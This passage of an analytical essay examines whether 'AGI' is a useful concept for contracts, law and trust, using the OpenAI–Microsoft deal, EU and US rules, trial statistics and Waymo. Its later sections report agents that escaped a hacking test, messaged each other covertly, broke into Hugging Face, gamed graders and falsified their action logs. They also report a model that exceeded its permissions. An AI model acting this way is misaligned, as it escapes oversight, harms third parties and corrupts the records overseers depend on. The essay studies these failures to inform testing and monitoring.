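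| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI | Restricted | Free, but with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology | No mention in the announcement |

With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but the panel could consider the question only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The panel therefore protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but could not prevent a late one. OpenAI might have had some reason to delay, because the limits on Microsoft's computing power applied only until a declaration.

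OpenAI had a much stronger reason to want an early verdict on AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20 per cent. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, getting the verdict a year earlier would save it about $10 billion.

Transformer also notes that nobody outside the companies knew how the panel would work or which definition it would use. Aguilera Briones found that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another, so changing the judges doesn't help much if each one uses a different definition. The companies could have largely determined the result by choosing the experts.

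### Dates instead of AGI

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft published a joint statement that nothing in the two companies' relationship had changed. In its version, which Willison quotes, OpenAI added that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same.

Two months later the companies changed the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one too, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

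The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge concluded the same. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely confirmed this in September, when he said that the term no longer had a contractual role.

According to one source, Microsoft traded exclusivity for certainty, and the published terms fit that description. The heading of Microsoft's announcement promised "long-term clarity". Before April, a successful claim of AGI would have ended Microsoft's income from the revenue share. That income now ends in 2030 or when the payments reach the cap, and neither condition depends on whether AGI has been achieved.

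The new terms also reduced the contractual risk of talking about AGI. Four months later, Brockman welcomed journalists to the age of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have had reason to ask whether he was about to call for the panel.

### How much one failed contract shows

The contract had faults unrelated to AGI. One side originally judged a question in which it had a large financial interest, a single verdict could change many valuable rights, and the companies kept important terms secret. Contracts like this can lead to disputes even when the trigger is simple. For example, people who sell a business sometimes accept a lower price plus a bonus if later sales reach a target. They can end up in court over whether the buyer held sales down to avoid paying the bonus, even though everyone agrees on what a sale is.

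The concept of AGI is still partly to blame. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried the charter's definition, then reportedly a profit figure, then a panel, and none gave them enough confidence to keep the trigger. No court ever tested the clause, and a judge might have managed to apply it, since judges apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day. But they do so by comparing new cases with centuries of earlier ones, and there is no agreed case of AGI to use for comparison.

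The concept of AGI was of some use to OpenAI in 2019. It led the company to ask who should control AI far more powerful than anything it had, and to settle on an answer before it had a product to sell. This is close to what Ord thinks such concepts are for. But OpenAI also used this rough idea to mark the exact point at which Microsoft's rights would end, which was a mistake. Microsoft's executives objected to the clause when AGI still seemed far off, so it was badly suited to a contract from the beginning, and progress in AI made the problem urgent.

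The contract gives a good reason not to use the term "AGI" where people with opposed interests must agree on whether it has been achieved, although one contract can't show how the term works in every agreement. That reason doesn't apply to a hospital board that uses the idea to avoid irreversible commitments, since nobody gains a legal right when the board changes its mind.

### What restricted Astra and stopped its successor

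OpenAI made two decisions in 2026 to change its conduct because of what its models could do and how they behaved, and the concept of AGI played no part in either.

A capability threshold is a stated level of one ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets such thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

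OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions because Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber ability. At the September launch, customers heard both a claim about AGI and this finding about cyber ability, but only the finding changed what they could buy. The comparison is slightly biased against AGI, because OpenAI had attached a rule to the cyber threshold and by then had no contractual rule attached to AGI. But OpenAI could have written a safety rule around AGI, and it chose specific abilities instead.

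The Critical finding concerns a model's ability, not its reliability, so it isn't a measure of trust. A few successful attacks are enough evidence of the worst that someone could do with the model. Greater reliability can be a reason both to trust a model and to restrict it. If a model writes a working attack in 999 attempts out of 1,000, a company testing its own defences can rely on it more than on a model that succeeds half the time. So can a criminal, which gives OpenAI more reason to restrict the more reliable model.

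OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to measuring trust, because it was based on tests showing that the model didn't reliably stay within the permissions people had given it. A hospital would want to know whether an agent stays within its permissions before letting it change appointments or send letters.

Even so, OpenAI made one decision for all customers rather than measuring trust in each domain. That makes sense for a company about to release a model to everyone, since it can't predict all the settings. The hospital would still need to know how often the model took unauthorised actions in the hospital's own systems.

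OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the tests and made both decisions, much as its board was once going to judge whether the company had reached AGI. The results are easier to believe because they cost the company sales. If OpenAI had reported that Astra fell just short of Critical, outsiders would have had more reason to ask for a panel. People can also disagree about words in the threshold such as "many" and "well-defended", though experts can at least watch a model break into a browser.

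### Generality and computing power in the law

Legislators have mostly avoided making legal duties depend on AGI, but some regulate generality. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make "general-purpose" AI models, which it describes as showing significant generality and able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These companies must give technical information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

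The European Commission's 2025 guidance includes a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model qualifies if its makers used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its makers used more computing power than that, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

The Act adds stricter duties for makers of models that pose "systemic risk". For example, they must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report major incidents. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model trained with fewer calculations to the group.

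California's SB 53 is based on a similar idea. It applies to "foundation models" trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. To count as a foundation model, a model must be designed for generality of output and be adaptable to many tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Engineers can estimate where a model falls before they build it. For a typical language model, they multiply six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs

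6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

That is three times the European threshold and less than a third of California's. Two engineers will get the same answer even if they disagree about whether the model is intelligent.

But the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model will do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training, so next year's model could fall below a threshold and still be more dangerous than this year's model above it. Nor can anyone tell from computing power whether the hospital's X-ray reader misses tumours. Like the eighteenth birthday, the threshold is easy to check but only a rough sign of what lawmakers care about. The European Union handles this fairly well by treating the threshold as a presumption that people can challenge.

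A bill in the US Congress would attach far heavier consequences to such a number. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety review was running, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Senate and House versions, and both were still in committee after the November 2026 elections. Penalties like that would give a developer just above the threshold a strong reason to care how officials count operations.

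European law gives some support to defenders of AGI as a concept, because it shows that a model's breadth can matter in itself. A fault in a general-purpose model can reach thousands of products whose makers often can't inspect the model, so it makes sense to put some duties on the model's maker instead of waiting to regulate each use.

A model can meet the European test for generality while being much worse than people at most work. The test doesn't depend on whether the model matches a median adult or a top professional, so regulators can apply it without settling the main disputes about AGI. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or controlling medical devices. European law therefore regulates both general models and the use of AI in particular settings without relying on the concept of AGI.

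### AGI in a defence law

At least one American statute uses the term "AGI". U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether America's adversaries are pursuing it and how to defend against its use. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

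Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here, because nobody can lose a licence or go to prison over the definition. The committee has to meet at least every three months and report by 31 January 2027, whatever AGI means and whether or not it arrives. If two members disagree about the definition, they can study both versions.

The term may not have been necessary either. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), named the same body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but Congress chose the name "Artificial Intelligence Futures". Following Togelius's suggestion, one could replace "AGI" in the law with "AI that can do most of the mental work of military staff". Most of the committee's duties would stay the same, but the duty to watch adversaries would become narrower, because a rival might pursue AI that speeds up weapons research without replacing many staff.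 Under the vaguer term, the committee can consider both kinds of AI.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, argue that the committee could make the Pentagon plan for AGI, which it might otherwise neglect. They also point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, that busy members may send subordinates, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The law required the committee to exist by 1 April 2026, but on 30 June they could find no public sign that it did. Lawmakers used the concept of AGI to orient planning in this case, but the case does not yet show that doing so leads to better plans.

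The same act treats AI already in use at the Pentagon differently. Basumallik and colleagues explain that section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing those models, with performance standards, testing procedures and levels of assessment that depend on the risk of the final use. That approach is much closer to measuring trust setting by setting. Congress used the concept of AGI to get officials to think about systems they couldn't test, but relied on the risk of each use for systems they could.

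Section 1533 also has weaknesses. The framework isn't due until June 2027 and the first full assessments until January 2028, by which time developers will have replaced most of today's models. The required assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems, used in some of the most important jobs, may have fewer users than that.

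### The "super intelligence" order

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". They don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his reason: "We don’t want to hear artificial because it’s not artificial." Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* also describes the new name as an attempt to improve public opinion of the technology, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent wanted stricter controls on AI.

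For now, the order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That includes a program that recommends films and the hospital's X-ray reader, regardless of how often the reader misses a tumour.

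With the new term, officials therefore don't have to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold of intelligence, as they would with AGI, because the definition has no such threshold. But the order creates a worse version of the problem that Toner described. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that specialists already used the term for AI far beyond human ability, and Toner had recommended it as a clearer word than AGI for that meaning. Readers could now take the same term to mean a film recommender in one document and a machine far more capable than humans in another.

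The confusion could affect legislation. Landes reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Under the order's definition, her ban would outlaw spam filters. The drafters of her bill would need their own definition, which would have to settle how far a system must surpass people, at which tasks, and who would judge. AGI raised the same questions with a lower threshold for performance.

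The order has had little legal effect outside government. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order places no duties on private companies and has no penalties, although the president posted in October that the White House considers people who say "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a Russian state news agency report, quotes a late November post in which he said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory.

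American officials and companies used more specific language when they agreed on precautions. On the day of the order, the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but according to Arnold & Porter, its commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". The commitments are to monitor models' abilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to have controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An auditor could look for evidence of each of these without deciding whether a model is super intelligent.

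The word may matter more if Congress changes its meaning. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems, and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, laws that now cover all AI might cover only the most advanced systems. A vendor could then market its X-ray reader to the hospital as super intelligent while arguing to a regulator that it didn't meet the legal definition.

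## Whether separate measurements can catch the risks of a general system

A hospital that ignores the vendor's label for its X-ray reader and relies on its own trial still makes three assumptions. It assumes that reading X-rays is separate from everything else the system could do, so a fault in one job won't affect the others. It assumes that next year's patients and scanners will resemble those in the trial. It also assumes that the system will behave the same way after the trial as during it.

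These assumptions are fairly safe for a narrow program that takes in an image and produces a report. They are much less safe for a general system, which may act outside its job, keeps getting new jobs, and may be able to tell when it is being tested. The most serious objection to measuring trust one setting at a time is therefore that a system could pass every test and still do great harm in a way that none of the tests covered.

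### How much a clean record proves

Even when all three assumptions hold, a trial reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails at a rate p, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, the hospital needs so many clean trials that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a good run. That gives

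n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Turned round, this means that after n clean trials the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The hospital needs few reports when mistakes are cheap. If an error costs $2,000, it can stop checking once the error rate is below 1.1 per cent, which about 270 clean reports would show. For a missed tumour, the cost of review put the limit at 0.011 per cent, so the hospital would need about 27,000 clean reports, which takes 16 months at 20,000 reports a year. Collecting this evidence costs nothing extra, because the radiologists would be checking every report during that time anyway, but the vendor may well replace the model before they finish. If a new version arrives every six months and the hospital restarts its count each time, it never gets past 10,000 clean reports. That is only enough to show that the error rate is below 0.03 per cent,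 nearly three times the limit.

A single mistake also makes the trial much longer.

| Errors found in the trial | Reports needed to show a rate below 0.011% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27,000 |
| 1 | 43,000 |
| 2 | 57,000 |

The shortest version of the test, which requires 27,000 reports without an error, would fail most systems that meet the error limit. A system whose true error rate was half the limit would pass only about 22 per cent of the time.

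The number of reports required becomes impractical for the failures that worry people most about general systems. Suppose the hospital feared an error that would cost $200 million, such as a system corrupting its patient records. The same rule would require 27 million clean reports, which would take about 1,350 years to collect. No hospital can rule out such an error by counting clean reports, even if the system only reads X-rays.

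### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Engineers met this problem earlier with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. They compared the cars with American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

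| What the test miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Safer cars are also harder to assess because they have fewer of the accidents that would reveal their failure rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence came in.

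When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now accounts for the most autonomous miles in the United States, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about three of the serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

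That is strong evidence, and insurance records support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with drivers of the newest cars.

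Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles required in the easiest of the RAND calculations.

Waymo's figures also cover a narrow setting. They leave out motorways, come from places with little snow, and combine many versions of the software. They also come from Waymo itself, although the company publishes the data and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The average covers uneven results, since injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 per cent but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that nobody can make the comparison for other companies unless they reveal how far their cars have driven.

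This example gives some support to domain-specific measures, because people didn't need a theory of machine intelligence to learn that these cars cause fewer injuries on these streets. But the calculation depends on neither the system nor the way people use it changing, as Lorenzo Strigini says in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A car company can roughly meet the second condition by choosing where its cars go. A general system can also fail where nobody thought to look, while a driverless car fails on the road, where people are looking for failures.

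### A hacking test that reached other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could attack practice software inside isolated computers. It had relaxed the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents had no permission to use the internet, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another.

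The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet, and eventually got into Hugging Face's systems to look for information about the test. Some also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93 per cent came from the unsolved 198.

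Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed outside account. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand transcripts. They found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack had quickly joined in. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part because they expected the results to be useful to the group and because they generally tended to help other agents.

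The origin of this behaviour is as worrying as the break-in for anyone who wants to measure trust setting by setting. OpenAI reviewed a training run that helped produce the main model and found that cheating by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during the run, and that training had rewarded it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common. The company believes the messages began because some models had learned to cooperate in exercises where cooperation was allowed, and then did it where it wasn't. Neither a test of hacking skill nor a test on X-rays would have measured this habit, which carried over from one kind of work to another.

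The incident also undermines calculations based on clean trials, which assume that each trial is independent. When hundreds of agents share what they discover, a failure in one can spread to all of them within hours, so a tester may learn little more from a thousand runs than from a few. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish the reliability of each agent from trust between agents, since a small error in one agent's output can spread through a network. A hospital that ran fifty copies of the same system on one network would have to test them together as well as individually.

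It is less certain how far these lessons apply to products. The main model involved was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never released, and it was working on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but that is the company's judgment of its own safeguards. The outside investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This one incident proves that a general system can break out of a setting, but the hospital can't infer from it how likely its own system is to do so.

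### When the system knows about the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. Testing more of those cars in the same laboratory would not have exposed the software. Similarly, if an AI system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises will not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

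The transcripts from July show that models can reason in detail about how somebody will grade them. Some agents had read in the published description of the hacking test that an answer counts only if the agent reached it in the intended way. Most already had the right answers by cheating, so they spent days trying to make their work look legitimate. OpenAI says that its own version of the test didn't check how agents reached their answers, so attacking another company did not raise their scores.

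At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents succeeded in falsifying part of the record, always on a small scale. In the cases observed, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human reader, but a hospital that relied on a system's log of its own actions would still be misled.

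The transcripts show that a model's beliefs about the grader can change its conduct. These agents knew they were being tested, because the exercise looked like an exercise, and they behaved worse because of it. A test can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is in use, as well as safer. The transcripts don't show that models behave better when they know they are being tested. They also don't show whether a model can recognise a test disguised as ordinary work, as Volkswagen's software in effect did.

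For X-rays, the hospital can partly solve this by judging the system on routine reports, without telling the vendor which ones its radiologists will examine, so the system is tested on its real work. It is harder to test how the system would act on a rare opportunity to do serious harm. The hospital can't give it a real chance to corrupt records, so it has to simulate one, and a capable system may notice the simulation.

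### Letting a system decide and being at its mercy

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, helps describe what separate tests miss by distinguishing two ways people rely on AI. In a decision-handoff, people let a system make decisions, either openly or because the person meant to approve them accepts whatever it recommends. In a trust-handoff, people put themselves in a position where the system could seriously harm them if it tried, and they count on it not to.

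People can give AI systems the power to ruin or seize control of an institution without letting them make its decisions, and vice versa. A company might make all its own decisions but have an AI write its software and guard its network, which would put the AI in a position to ruin the company. In principle, a government could also let AI systems make its decisions while other systems and people watched them closely enough to stop them from seizing control, though the draft describes this as hard to imagine. The two also call for different evidence. A charity might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to the board or refuse to leave, and still not appoint her because she would take the charity in the wrong direction.

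Decisions can be handed over to an AI fairly well domain by domain. A hospital can let the system decide which X-rays are normal but not which patients need surgery, and can measure the quality of each kind of decision. In the draft's own hospital example, managers might let an AI make many decisions about patients' care because it is more competent than the staff, and they would then also be trusting it not to kill the patients.

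People's vulnerability to a system can't be measured one setting at a time in the same way, because it depends on everything the system can reach at once. Suppose the hospital uses one general model to read X-rays, review old images for missed tumours, write to patients and book their follow-up appointments, and the model passes a separate test for each job. If the model misses 1 per cent of tumours when it reads X-rays, and an unrelated reviewer would miss a tenth of those, one tumour in a thousand gets past both. If the same model does the review and misses the same tumours again, one in a hundred gets through. This can happen without any bad intent, but a model that had a reason to hide its mistakes could also fail to send the letter or book the appointment that would have exposed them.

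Testing a model separately in each job can't settle whether it would misuse the combined access of those jobs, because it has no opportunity to do so until someone gives it that access. A clean record from before then only shows how the model behaved when it had less power.

A reader commenting on the draft objected that "trust handoff" is hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but nobody says that the shareholders have handed them trust. The commenter thought it more natural to ask how much oversight people have, and how much control is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among several competing ones. The draft's author was also dissatisfied with the term and asked for alternatives.

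The complaint is fair, and it resembles the complaint against "AGI", since both "AGI" and "handoff" treat a matter of degree as an event. But the hospital can make the idea of a handoff concrete by listing, for each system, the worst thing the system could do with its present access, who would notice, how soon, and whether they could undo it. Those questions have answers even when nobody can say whether a handoff has taken place.

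### What permissions, gradual release and monitoring repair

Supporters of measuring trust setting by setting can reply that sensible institutions never rely on tests alone. These institutions also limit what a system can access, introduce it gradually and monitor it in use.

Limiting a system's permissions is the most effective way to keep settings separate. An AI system that can only open X-ray images and write draft reports can't endanger the whole hospital, as long as those limits hold. OpenAI's agents got around their limits through a service they were allowed to use for installing ordinary software. Whether limits are strong enough depends on how good the system is at getting past them, which is unrelated to how well it reads X-rays. A hospital can't measure that ability, but a developer can, and capability thresholds for hacking already give developers a reason to do so.

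The July incident also suggests an easier precaution, which is to give the system an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the incident. A hospital can instruct the reader to return a blurred image unread, and count that as a correct response when measuring performance.

Gradual release addresses the worry that future cases won't resemble the tested ones. After n clean uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so if the hospital doubles its total use, it should expect no more than about three failures among the next n. If it jumps to a hundred times as many uses, it could see about 300. Expanding in small steps limits how many people an unknown fault can hurt before someone finds it. It also brings in new scanners and new kinds of patient a few at a time. Kalra and Paddock wanted roughly this for cars, and Waymo's safety record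 comes mostly from miles its cars drove in service.

Total harm can still grow as the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that autonomous vehicles in the United States had about 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while the miles they drove rose by a factor of 3.3. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled. That may still be an improvement if human drivers would have had more incidents over the same distance, but a regulator has to look at both the rate and the total. Gradual release also doesn't protect against a failure so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

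Monitoring makes up for some of what tests miss, because it covers real use. How well it works depends on the people who receive the warnings. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after they got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

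Some evidence for monitoring is encouraging. Although agents tampered with records of their actions, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents didn't seem to disguise their written reasoning, and many openly described there what they were doing. OpenAI is now spending much more on computing power to monitor that reasoning. Nobody knows whether future models' reasoning will be as easy to read. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR admits that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

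Together, these precautions help a good deal when the system cannot get past its barriers and works more slowly than its supervisors, but much less when it can quickly find a way around the barriers. The hospital therefore needs to know something about the system as a whole before deciding how much to rely on its separate tests.

### Generality as one factor in trust

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested how institutions could address the risks of general-purpose systems without waiting for AGI. They proposed additions to the voluntary guidance on AI risk that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing. They argued that general-purpose systems differ in kind from narrower ones because people can apply them to many sectors at once and they can develop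 abilities that nobody expected. The same weakness could therefore cause failures in several high-stakes fields together.

They listed ways of measuring generality among their ideas for later versions of the guidance, separate from the advice they considered ready to use. Four years later, the European Union and California use breadth to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither law provides a numerical measure of breadth that a hospital could consider alongside an error rate.

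The hospital could still consider generality now. Suppose two X-ray readers have equally good records, but one is a narrow program and the other is a general agent that can also write software and use a network. The board would have no reason to trust the general agent less with the images. But before connecting it to anything, the board should also ask for evidence from the developer about how the agent behaves when it is stuck, a test of whether it stays within its permissions, and a different system to review its work. Most of these extra requirements would be unnecessary if the hospital removed the agent's tools and network access, because the danger comes from combining broad abilities with access.

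Anyone who thought separate tests were enough has to concede this, but it gives less support to keeping AGI as the thing to measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which few people would have called AGI. A company that had postponed strict controls until AGI arrived would have had none in July. A system with hardly any breadth can also be dangerous if it is very good at breaking into computers and somebody connects it to one.

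The board also couldn't tell from a verdict that a system is AGI whether the system can get past the limits on its access, or what it tends to do when it can't finish a task. A system could respect or ignore its permissions whether it matches an educated adult in every mental ability or falls well short.

The loose idea of a general system is somewhat useful here, as it is for planning. Someone who thinks of the hospital's AI as an X-ray reader, a letter writer and a booking clerk will order a separate test for each job. They are more likely to ask what it could do with its combined access if they think of it as one very capable new system.
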